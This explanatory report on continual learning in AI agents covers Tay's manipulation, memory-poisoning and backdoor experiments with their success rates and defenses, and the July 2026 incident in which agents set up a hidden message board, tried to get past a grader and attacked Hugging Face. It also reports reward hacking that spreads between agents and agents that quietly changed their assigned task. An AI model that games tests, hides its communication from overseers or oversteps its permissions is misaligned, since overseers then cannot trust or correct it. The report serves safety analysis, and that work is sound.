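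Keeping customers' data separate doesn't stop a large company from pooling what its own agents learn. Suppose a bank has 50,000 agents, each working eight hours a day. Together they gain 400,000 hours of experience a day, as much as five people get in their careers. In the power-law model used earlier, with exponents of 0.1 to 0.3, a pooled fleet of a million agents would be only 1.3 to 2.5 times as skilled as the bank's, but 4 to 51 times as skilled as a small firm's fleet of two. Contracts that keep data separate therefore hold back small firms much more than large ones. The bank's experience is also probably more relevant to its own work than the experience of a million agents working elsewhere.

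A company of that size might also merge its agents' weights. Pathways AI argues that averaging the weights of separately trained copies often preserves much of what each has learned, so a firm's agents could learn separately, merge and then separate again. It predicts that security and privacy concerns will prevent different firms from doing this with each other. But it suggests ways around those concerns, such as a holding company that buys many businesses and combines their data, or a market in which firms sell trained models or stores of notes. These ideas are speculative, though a holding company would need no new technology to start collecting the data.

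Consumer products have weaker protections. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* lets people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic may use their data to improve Claude, including data from Claude Code when they use it through those accounts. A freelance bookkeeper with a personal subscription could therefore share clients' records for training without the clients' consent. Few individual users have a security team to test an update before it reaches them.

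These contracts also don't restrict people who run open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that runs one can still pin versions and require approval for changes, but it has to set up those controls itself. In controlled experiments, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* found that an agent with access to a model's weights and training tools sometimes retrained the model without being asked.

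The contracts don't cover an AI company's use of its own models either. A developer doesn't need customers' permission to learn from its own employees' sessions, and its employees may have a model months before customers do, as Anthropic's employees did with Mythos. If a developer discovered a way for agents to learn on the job, it could pool for months what its internal agents learned while every customer was still using a pinned model.

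## Microsoft's Tay and later attacks on what AI systems remember

Most of the people whose reactions trained ChatGPT and Cursor's Composer were customers who wanted a useful product. But when a system learns from anyone who talks to it, some of those people will want it to do harm. Microsoft found out how quickly this can happen when it released a chatbot called Tay in March 2016.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

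Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on March 23, 2016, with the personality of a flippant 19-year-old. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft's engineers first trained Tay on anonymized public data and material written by comedians, and expected it to pick up more patterns of speech from its conversations. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft said at launch that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

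At first, Tay bantered and told lame jokes. A few hours after the launch, someone on 4chan, a message board popular with trolls, posted a link to Tay's account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users found that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after "repeat after me." BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to provoke an antisemitic remark, got a polite refusal, and then dictated such a remark for Tay to repeat. More people joined in once they saw that this worked.

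Tay posted about 96,000 tweets in 16 hours. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive ones, blocked some of the users responsible, and took Tay offline shortly after midnight. That Friday, Microsoft apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. It said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, staff accidentally put Tay back online during a test. The bot got stuck telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should rest, and Microsoft shut it down again.

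### How much Tay actually learned

Many of Tay's worst tweets don't show any learning, although people often describe Tay as an AI that learned to be a Nazi in a day. A program can repeat a sentence on command without remembering it afterward. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* recounts an analysis by Russell Thomas, a doctoral student, who concluded that the repeat command was a rule left over from ALICE, an open-source library for scripted chatbots. If so, the flaw would have existed even if Tay had been unable to learn. Thomas's conclusion is an outsider's inference, and Microsoft hasn't confirmed it.

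Tay also made offensive remarks that weren't copied from users. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism." IEEE Spectrum attributes this reply to what trolls had taught Tay. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reports that Tay made an obscene remark about Taylor Swift to the reporter, who had done little more than tease the bot.

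Even these replies have several possible explanations. Tay might have stored users' sentences and reused them, or its weights might have changed during the day. It might also have picked up the language from the data it was trained on before release. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* noted at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned from its users, and Microsoft hasn't published enough about the mechanism to settle the question.

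Tay is therefore weaker evidence about continual learning than its reputation suggests. It is much better evidence that strangers will look for ways to make a public AI system misbehave, and that they can find one within hours. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity, and it also gave canned answers on a few sensitive topics. But these precautions didn't cover users who dictated the offensive text.

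### The contrast with XiaoIce

Microsoft had some reason to expect better, because it had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014. Santa Clara University quotes a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese people exchanged messages with XiaoIce, often when they were heartbroken or had lost a job. In its apology, Microsoft said Tay was an attempt to find out whether such a bot would be as captivating in a very different culture. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had seen no similar attack on its bots in China or Japan.

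The bots had different users, languages and platforms, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. One plausible factor is that Tay replied in public. This gave trolls much more reason to provoke it than a private conversation would, because each success entertained an audience and showed other people how to do it.

XiaoIce's record was a poor guide to how Tay would fare among people who wanted it to fail. A staged rollout of a learning agent could have the same problem. If the early users are all friendly, the trial reveals little about what a hostile user could teach the agent.

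### Why it matters that a lesson lasts

A model's context window contains both its instructions and the text of any document it opens. Developers label the parts and train the model to trust some more than others, but the model can still mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by hiding instructions in material that an agent is likely to read. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been fixed. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

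Learning makes this problem harder. Suppose our bookkeeping agent reads a message from the accountant saying that product samples have their own account, and then a forged letter saying that a supplier has changed banks. Both look like useful facts, and an agent that rejected all such facts would never learn the job. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. This partly supports the danger step in the argument for a sudden jump, because a feature that helps an agent learn also gives attackers more opportunities.

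A stored lesson can also do harm many times. If *w* is the chance that an agent saves a false memory, *r* the chance that it retrieves the memory for a later relevant job, *u* the chance that it then acts on it, and *n* the number of such jobs, the expected number of harmful actions is

*H* = *w* × *r* × *u* × *n*

Suppose the forged letter has a 50 percent chance of entering the agent's memory, and the agent pays that supplier 20 times before anyone notices. If *r* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.8, the expected number of misdirected payments is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 20, or about seven. An agent without memory could misdirect only the payments it made while the letter was in its context window. If a hundred agents shared one memory store and each made 20 such payments, the expected number would be 720. Sharing also has an advantage, because a hundred firms are more likely than one to notice the fraud, and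 deleting one entry could protect them all.

### Experiments with planted memories

Researchers call this kind of attack memory poisoning. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier study reported that attacks put false entries into memory over 95 percent of the time, but largely under idealized conditions. More recent experiments use conditions less favorable to the attacker.

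In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker could alter a document the user would show to an assistant, but couldn't see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations. They tested six leading models on 700 pairings of a false memory with a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or computer code. Of the false memories, 500 were about things such as the user's preferences or beliefs, and 200 were about actions, such as where the user wanted files sent.

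When the models managed their own memory, they stored 64 to 99.8 percent of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and 6.5 to 97 percent of those about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest of both kinds. In separate tests, a memory manager retrieved a planted memory at least 90 percent of the time when the user's new request was on a related subject, but at most 18 percent of the time when it wasn't. On related agent tasks, the models acted on a retrieved memory 60 to 89 percent of the time. When a related request followed, the whole attack succeeded 41 to 74 percent of the time for preferences and beliefs, and 3 to 66 percent of the time for actions.

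The researchers also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. This shows that real products are vulnerable, but not how often an average attack would work, because these attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single planted instruction through long sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, testing five memory systems. When all the tasks in a sequence were of one kind, the agent later did what the attacker wanted at least once in 15 to 46 percent of sequences, depending on the memory system. When another AI model tailored the planted text to each system, the range rose to 30 to 71 percent.

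The instruction could also spread within an agent's memory. After acting on it, the agent sometimes wrote new notes that contained it, so deleting the original entry might leave copies behind. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes may make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The planted instruction then influenced at most 5.3 percent of later tasks in any system, and none in one system. In the worst-affected system, though, 45 percent of the sequences still included at least one task that it influenced. These results suggest that our bookkeeping agent might be easiest to mislead in its first few weeks, when its memory would hold few notes besides the false one.

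### Attempts outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to influence what assistants remember. When a visitor clicked the button, the assistant received a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

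Schneier on Security's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* quotes Microsoft's warning that this could bias advice on health, finance and security without the user's knowledge. The prompts are evidence of attempts, but not of how many assistants saved the instruction or how many people got worse advice. They also show that wanting to sell more products is enough to motivate attackers, who need not be trolls or criminals. Microsoft found free tools that made the technique easy to use.

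There is less evidence of greater harm. In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint warned that hidden text on a web page could become a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The warning was a threat model, an analysis of what an attacker could do, not a report of an attack on a customer. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which people manipulated Meta's customer support agents with false or misleading information, but agents can be misled by false information without storing it.

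### How well the defenses work

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several ways to stop models from saving false memories. The table gives the percentage of false memories about preferences and beliefs that four of the models stored.

| Defense | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 95.0 |
| A plain instruction not to save memories because outside text says to | 96.8 | 94.6 | 21.0 | 86.6 |
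| A better instruction, developed with GEPA | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| The GEPA instruction, against an attack adapted to it | 2.6 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Tags and a reminder that outside text is untrusted | 69.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

The GEPA instruction worked very well until the attacker could adapt to it. Tags worked for most of these models but not for GPT-5.4. With the GEPA instruction, the models still saved memories when users directly asked them to, so a developer could use it without giving up the memory feature. The researchers also had some success detecting attacks from patterns in a model's internal activity and using a second model to find the malicious text before the assistant read the document.

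Checking memories after an agent has written them seems to be less effective. In *MemPoison* (2026), a filter that looked for unusual memories still let the attacker corrupt 43 percent of responses. Cleaning the stored text reduced this to 27 percent overall, but only to 37 percent at the hardest of three difficulty levels. False entries from tools or other agents did more damage than those directly from users. This matters for office agents, which get much of their information from tools.

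*Membrane* (2026) reported better results for a memory that helps a guard program recognize harmful requests. When attackers poisoned 20 percent of the new lessons, the share of harmful requests that got past the guard rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 percent, though the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused rose from 10.8 to 15.4 percent. The system rarely retrieved the false entries, and a second check removed at least a third of the ones it retrieved. The guard also treated its memories as evidence, not as orders. Our bookkeeping agent could treat a remembered change of bank details the same way and call the supplier before paying, but it would lose much of the benefit of memory if it had to confirm everything it remembered.

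### When clean data strengthens the poison

All these attacks target text memory. A harmful lesson in a model's weights would be harder to find and remove. Pooling examples across a fleet might not protect it, even if good examples outnumbered bad ones by millions to a few. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding good examples can sometimes make the problem worse.

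The researchers studied backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. They then trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German.

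Next, they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The trained model then answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question included the name Michael, and never when it didn't. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

The explanation they propose starts with the fact that every poisoned example contained both a number task and the name Michael. The model couldn't tell which of the two went with German, and training favored the number task because it was the more prominent feature. Ordinary questions contain no number task, so the German never appeared. The clean lists showed that number tasks didn't go with German, which left the name. In a simple statistical model of this process, the fraction of the trait that comes through is

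*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c))

*n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, the formula gives about 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 percent with the 100,000 clean ones added.

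The effect also appeared with harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean ones with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 15.7 percent. The rate stayed at about 4 percent under the ordinary prompt.

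This could be a serious problem for a developer that pools lessons from many firms. Suppose one customer's sessions contain a subtle fault, and the customer's name appears in all of them. A test model trained on those sessions alone might look harmless. But a model trained on those sessions mixed with similar work from thousands of other firms might show the fault whenever that customer's name came up. Clarke and colleagues describe a similar risk when a developer trains one model on the output of several specialized ones, an arrangement close to the "hive mind" that Patel described.

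The evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor, and unrelated clean data did not produce it. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared. Developers might reduce the risk by removing customers' names and other identifying features before pooling their data, but Clarke and colleagues haven't tested this as a defense.

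### Tay as a warning

Tay's failure was very easy to notice because the offensive tweets were public and users complained within hours. Microsoft could end the problem by turning off one account. People who expect learning systems to fail early, visibly and with little harm can fairly cite Tay as an example.

A planted memory would be much harder to notice. It might affect one user in private, and only when a relevant request came up weeks later. By the time someone found it, the agent might have sent payments that the firm couldn't recover. A backdoor in shared weights could affect far more people and still not show up in tests that didn't include the trigger. It would also be hard to know which checkpoint to restore, because those tests couldn't show which ones contained the backdoor.

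Tay made Microsoft more cautious. Its successor, Zo, ran from 2016 to 2019 and avoided politics and religion, leaving the conversation if a user kept pressing. Zo still made an offensive remark about the Quran to a reporter. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI.

It is harder to show that Tay made other companies cautious. Developers have reasons unrelated to trolls for keeping a released model's weights fixed, including catastrophic forgetting, the cost of repeated testing and customers' need for predictable software. Privacy is reason enough to keep each user's memories separate. Companies also don't always learn from one another's failures. NDTV recalled in 2016 that Bot or Not?, a game whose chatbot learned from its players, had gone wrong after it became popular on Reddit, two years before Microsoft released Tay.

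## Agents that pick up behaviour from one another

Memory poisoning needs an attacker, but agents that read one another's work can pick up bad habits without anyone intending it and without any change to their weights. This matters for the pooling and danger steps of the argument for a sudden jump, because any channel that spreads useful lessons from one agent to the rest of a fleet can also spread harmful ones.

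### One cheat in a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied how cheating spreads among coding agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and fixed the design, analysis and predictions of each in advance. The total of 20,111 agents across the experiments counts some agents once per round, and about four-fifths of the total ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

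Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, the test might require 13 when the right answer was 12, so every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it required, which is a form of reward hacking.

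When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The software marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so a successful cheat got that label and honest work didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

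The contrast between 7 and 94 percent exaggerates the effect of the teammate. The team instructions also said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and in a follow-up that sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat before they had seen another agent do it. A later experiment gives a fairer comparison because it varied the number of accepted cheats in the file.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
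|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in another study that Vaid cites.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating doesn't always spread, and two problems are too few to show how often it would.

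### Why rejecting the cheat did not stop it

Agents copied a cheat less often when the file marked it as rejected, but many still copied it. In one experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, which reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated.

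Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. They can also find a method that works in the file, when every honest program has failed. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still read the method. If our bookkeeping agent splits a payment to stay under the approval limit and the entry is marked as a violation, other agents can learn from it both that this was wrong and how to do it. Deleting the entry might work better, but Vaid hasn't tested that.

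Warnings reduced cheating, especially when they came early. When the cheat had no label and an honest agent warned the team in its chat, 20 percent of agents cheated, but 82 percent cheated despite the same warning when the software had already accepted the cheat.

Researchers at Google DeepMind saw a similar pattern without planting a cheat. tbreak reports that they gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and a shared library. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, messaged their peers and filed complaints. skybrian writes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* that nobody was monitoring the complaint box.

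### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a security evaluation, intending them to work in isolation. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and many of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

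About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, posting over 70,000 messages and files. It began when one agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined it.

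The agent that started the board passed a file of its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Working habits also spread. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used, another had the same idea independently five hours later, and other agents eventually copied the arrangement. Agents that found the board after July 13 learned the earlier group's method of signing messages. The weights stayed fixed because this was an evaluation rather than training, but a latecomer could still start from what hundreds of others had worked out.

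The agents also spread a false belief among themselves. They soon found a way to work out the answers they needed, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the answers improperly. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so any of them could have submitted the answer and stopped. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected.

That belief seems to have motivated most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. Ninety-seven wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Agents often shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some risked failing their own tasks to run an experiment for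 the others.

Many agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One noted this but continued, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, one of which is that agents adopted one another's goals. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on a real company's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO." A few agents refused and left.

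These agents were not typical of AI products. About 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had fewer safeguards than customers' agents do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and harness it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same evaluation. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol itself to read most of the material.

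In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes another such incident, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 18,000 posts on a German message board.

The July incident is discouraging evidence on the notice step. A team at OpenAI saw message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or its significance. OpenAI found the agents' activity through security monitoring only on July 19, eleven days after the agents had set up the new board. OpenAI says its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running that system on these evaluations.

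### Goals that favor their own spread

The cheats in Vaid's experiments spread because they worked. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen, discusses goals that give an agent a reason to spread them. An agent may adopt an odd goal in a few sessions out of many thousands, and the goal normally disappears when the session ends. But an agent that seeks lasting influence has a reason to pass the goal on to later instances. If it can write to a memory they read, it can leave them a note. Instances that accept the goal may leave further notes, so a goal that was very rare at release could become common without further training.

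Suppose one instance of our bookkeeping agent comes to prefer round numbers, while another decides that agents should control payments without human approval. Only the one that wants control over payments has a reason to persuade others, because it can't achieve much alone.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes this as the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers' aims in the near future, though quite unlikely with current models. A model that was hostile from the start would have to hide its goal throughout testing, whereas a goal that appears only during real work, and rarely even then, might never come up in a test.

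*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series on LessWrong, adds that agents may think about their goals while they work. An agent with memory could save its conclusions, and any other instances that shared that memory could adopt them.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that text memories would favor dangerous goals so strongly. The commenter argues that reinforcement learning puts a model under much more pressure than the selection of notes does, so if that training hasn't produced a desire for power, notes are unlikely to. The commenter concedes that this argument is weaker if a developer works hard to prevent such goals in training but does nothing about them afterward.

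In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested self-spreading goals in teams of six coding agents. They gave one agent a belief and instructions to spread it. Another model had rewritten this text over several generations to make it more persuasive. They counted a teammate as converted only if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Beliefs spread poorly when one agent had to pass them on to the rest of the team. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited. Their results suggest that, however determined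 an agent is to spread a goal, it will spread only if other agents accept it.

Anthropic has seen a value spread through shared notes in its own research. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) recounts the case from the company's August 2026 risk report. Agents doing legitimate safety research were looking for ways to make training data that could get past safety monitoring. One of them objected, decided only to polish existing methods, and recorded this in a notebook the agents shared. Later agents did the same. The automated scores looked normal, and staff learned of the change three days later, when someone wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook. Many people would sympathize with the objection, but the agents had changed their assignment without telling anyone.

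### What companies' risk reports include

In spring 2026, few developers discussed this kind of spread in their published safety reports. Redwood Research looked at reports on Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5, Meta's Muse Spark and Claude Mythos Preview, and found it discussed only in the Mythos report. That report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), gave as a key reason for reassurance that Mythos wasn't good enough at careful, secret, long-term planning to spread a bad goal unnoticed. Redwood largely agreed, but expects that reason to stop applying soon. It also criticized Anthropic for leaving the issue out of its overall assessment of risk.

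In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That rating covers much more than behaviour spreading between agents. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was building training environments to teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, including those from persuasive peers. OpenAI was responding to an incident, whereas Redwood wants developers to estimate the risk for each new model in advance.

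### What shared memory or shared weights would change

The agents in Vaid's teams shared a task and could read one another's work. The agents on OpenAI's message board had different exercises, but most were trying to beat the same grader. Most deployed agents share neither a task nor a communication channel, and contracts that keep customers' data separate help keep it that way.

Agents that belong to different people meet in some places, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. But people can tell their agents what to post there, so it is hard to know whether an idea spread between agents without human help.

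Ordinary notes may also pass on bad habits less effectively than direct contact does. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty file. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39 percent cheated. But those notes weren't meant to spread cheating, and notes from an agent with a goal to promote might be more persuasive.

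A memory shared by a whole fleet would increase the number of readers. Suppose that *k* agents read what one agent writes, and that each has a chance *p* of copying a bad habit from it. At first, each agent with the habit passes it on to an average of

*R* = *k* × *p*

others, and the habit spreads if *R* is above 1. With six readers, it dies out if *p* is below about 17 percent. With 10,000 readers, *p* has to be below 0.01 percent. If agents copied half of the time, a warning that made copying ten times rarer would reduce *R* from 3 to 0.3 among six readers, but only from 5,000 to 500 among 10,000. In practice many agents would never retrieve the note.

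The formula also treats *p* as an average, but instances of one model may nearly all react to a note in the same way. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment caused by what agents read might be correlated across instances. A note might then affect most of a fleet or almost none of it, and a trial with a few instances would be informative only if they read the same note.

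Redwood suggests giving groups of agents separate memories, deleting memories periodically, and using a monitoring model that has no access to the shared memory. However, separating or deleting memories loses useful lessons, and a monitor without access to the shared memory may be unable to interpret what an agent is doing.

Behaviour that spreads through text at least leaves evidence. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the July incident because the messages and the agents' reasoning survived, although about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some output that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the grader. The LessWrong series argues that the risks are much more severe when people can't read what agents have learned, as is usual with changes to weights. It also points out that text is dangerous in one way, because an agent can copy its own files much more easily than it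 can copy a model.

If a developer trained a shared model on its agents' experience, a habit could spread to instances that had never read the messages. Willison raises this possibility about agents that left one another answers on a public wiki. If OpenAI was training the model at the time, later agents may have started out already knowing where to find the wiki. Nobody has confirmed this, but OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind the July attack.

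OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6, when it rebuilt the service the agents were using. Deleting the old messages did not change the weights, and two days later an agent on a new evaluation worked out on its own that it could leave messages for others and started the board that led to the attack.

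## Safety testing when the system keeps changing

People who expect gradual change count on someone noticing faults while they are still small. Before a release, developers rely mostly on safety tests to find them. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update because none of them measured it, but users did receive the same model that the company had tested. A system that learns on the job could pass thorough tests and become unsafe afterward.

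### Why a test result goes out of date

A safety test evaluates one checkpoint of a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates why this matters with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before its release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. If its weights stay fixed, those findings hold until the next version. But if its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, six months later people are using a model that nobody has tested.

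CodeBot could change in several ways without anyone attacking it. Some of its users are security researchers, and it learns how to break into systems from their legitimate work. Other users argue when it refuses a request. Most of them have a good reason, so CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies people, and refuses less often. It might also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously with testers than with customers. This last change would be especially hard to notice, because repeating the original tests would give reassuring results.

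Testing more often would catch some of these changes, but it is expensive. In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, given in 2025 and 2026, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Chan argues that current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and that developers also can't keep repeating the reinforcement learning that makes models behave well. Cursor tests every new version of Composer, but it has only one shared model, updates it a few times a day, and uses tests that mostly measure coding.

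Frequent tests can also become less informative. If the system learns from the test sessions, it may learn to pass the tests instead of to be safe. An evaluator can avoid the most direct form of this problem by testing a copy and then deleting it. But a developer that keeps only the updates that pass the same tests will still gradually fit the model to those tests.

Chan suggests some checks that take fewer resources. One is to monitor a model with classifiers while people use it. Classifiers that use the model's internal activity perform about as well as those built on a language model, with a fraction of the computation. Another is metamorphic testing, which doesn't require the tester to know the right answer. The tester changes a detail of a request that shouldn't matter and checks that the response stays the same. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day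 and night, even if the laws have changed since its release. For our bookkeeping agent, a tester could submit the same doubtful expense claim once from a clerk and once from a director. However, an agent that had become equally lax with everyone would pass this test. Chan doesn't expect these methods to be enough by themselves.

The Oxford article proposes monitoring the model's internals. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might see a safeguard weakening before the model's behavior changed. But current methods for studying a model's internals rely on the model staying the same, and there is no mature way to follow a feature through a long series of updates.

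### Agents that became less safe through ordinary work

Experiments have already shown safety declining in agents that learned from ordinary tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this "misevolution." In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on a standard set of software problems and wrote down strategies from its experience. Its weights didn't change, but with these notes in its context window, it refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

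In another experiment, a customer service agent remembered its past conversations and the ratings it received. The researchers ran 100 rounds and tested the agent on ten requests after every tenth round. Its safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. The researchers found in the logs that, shortly before the collapse, the agent had given a refund to a customer with an unreasonable claim and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The experiment shows that an agent can pass several tests in a row and then change quickly because of one event, but it was a small simulation with only ten test requests, so it can't show how common such collapses are.

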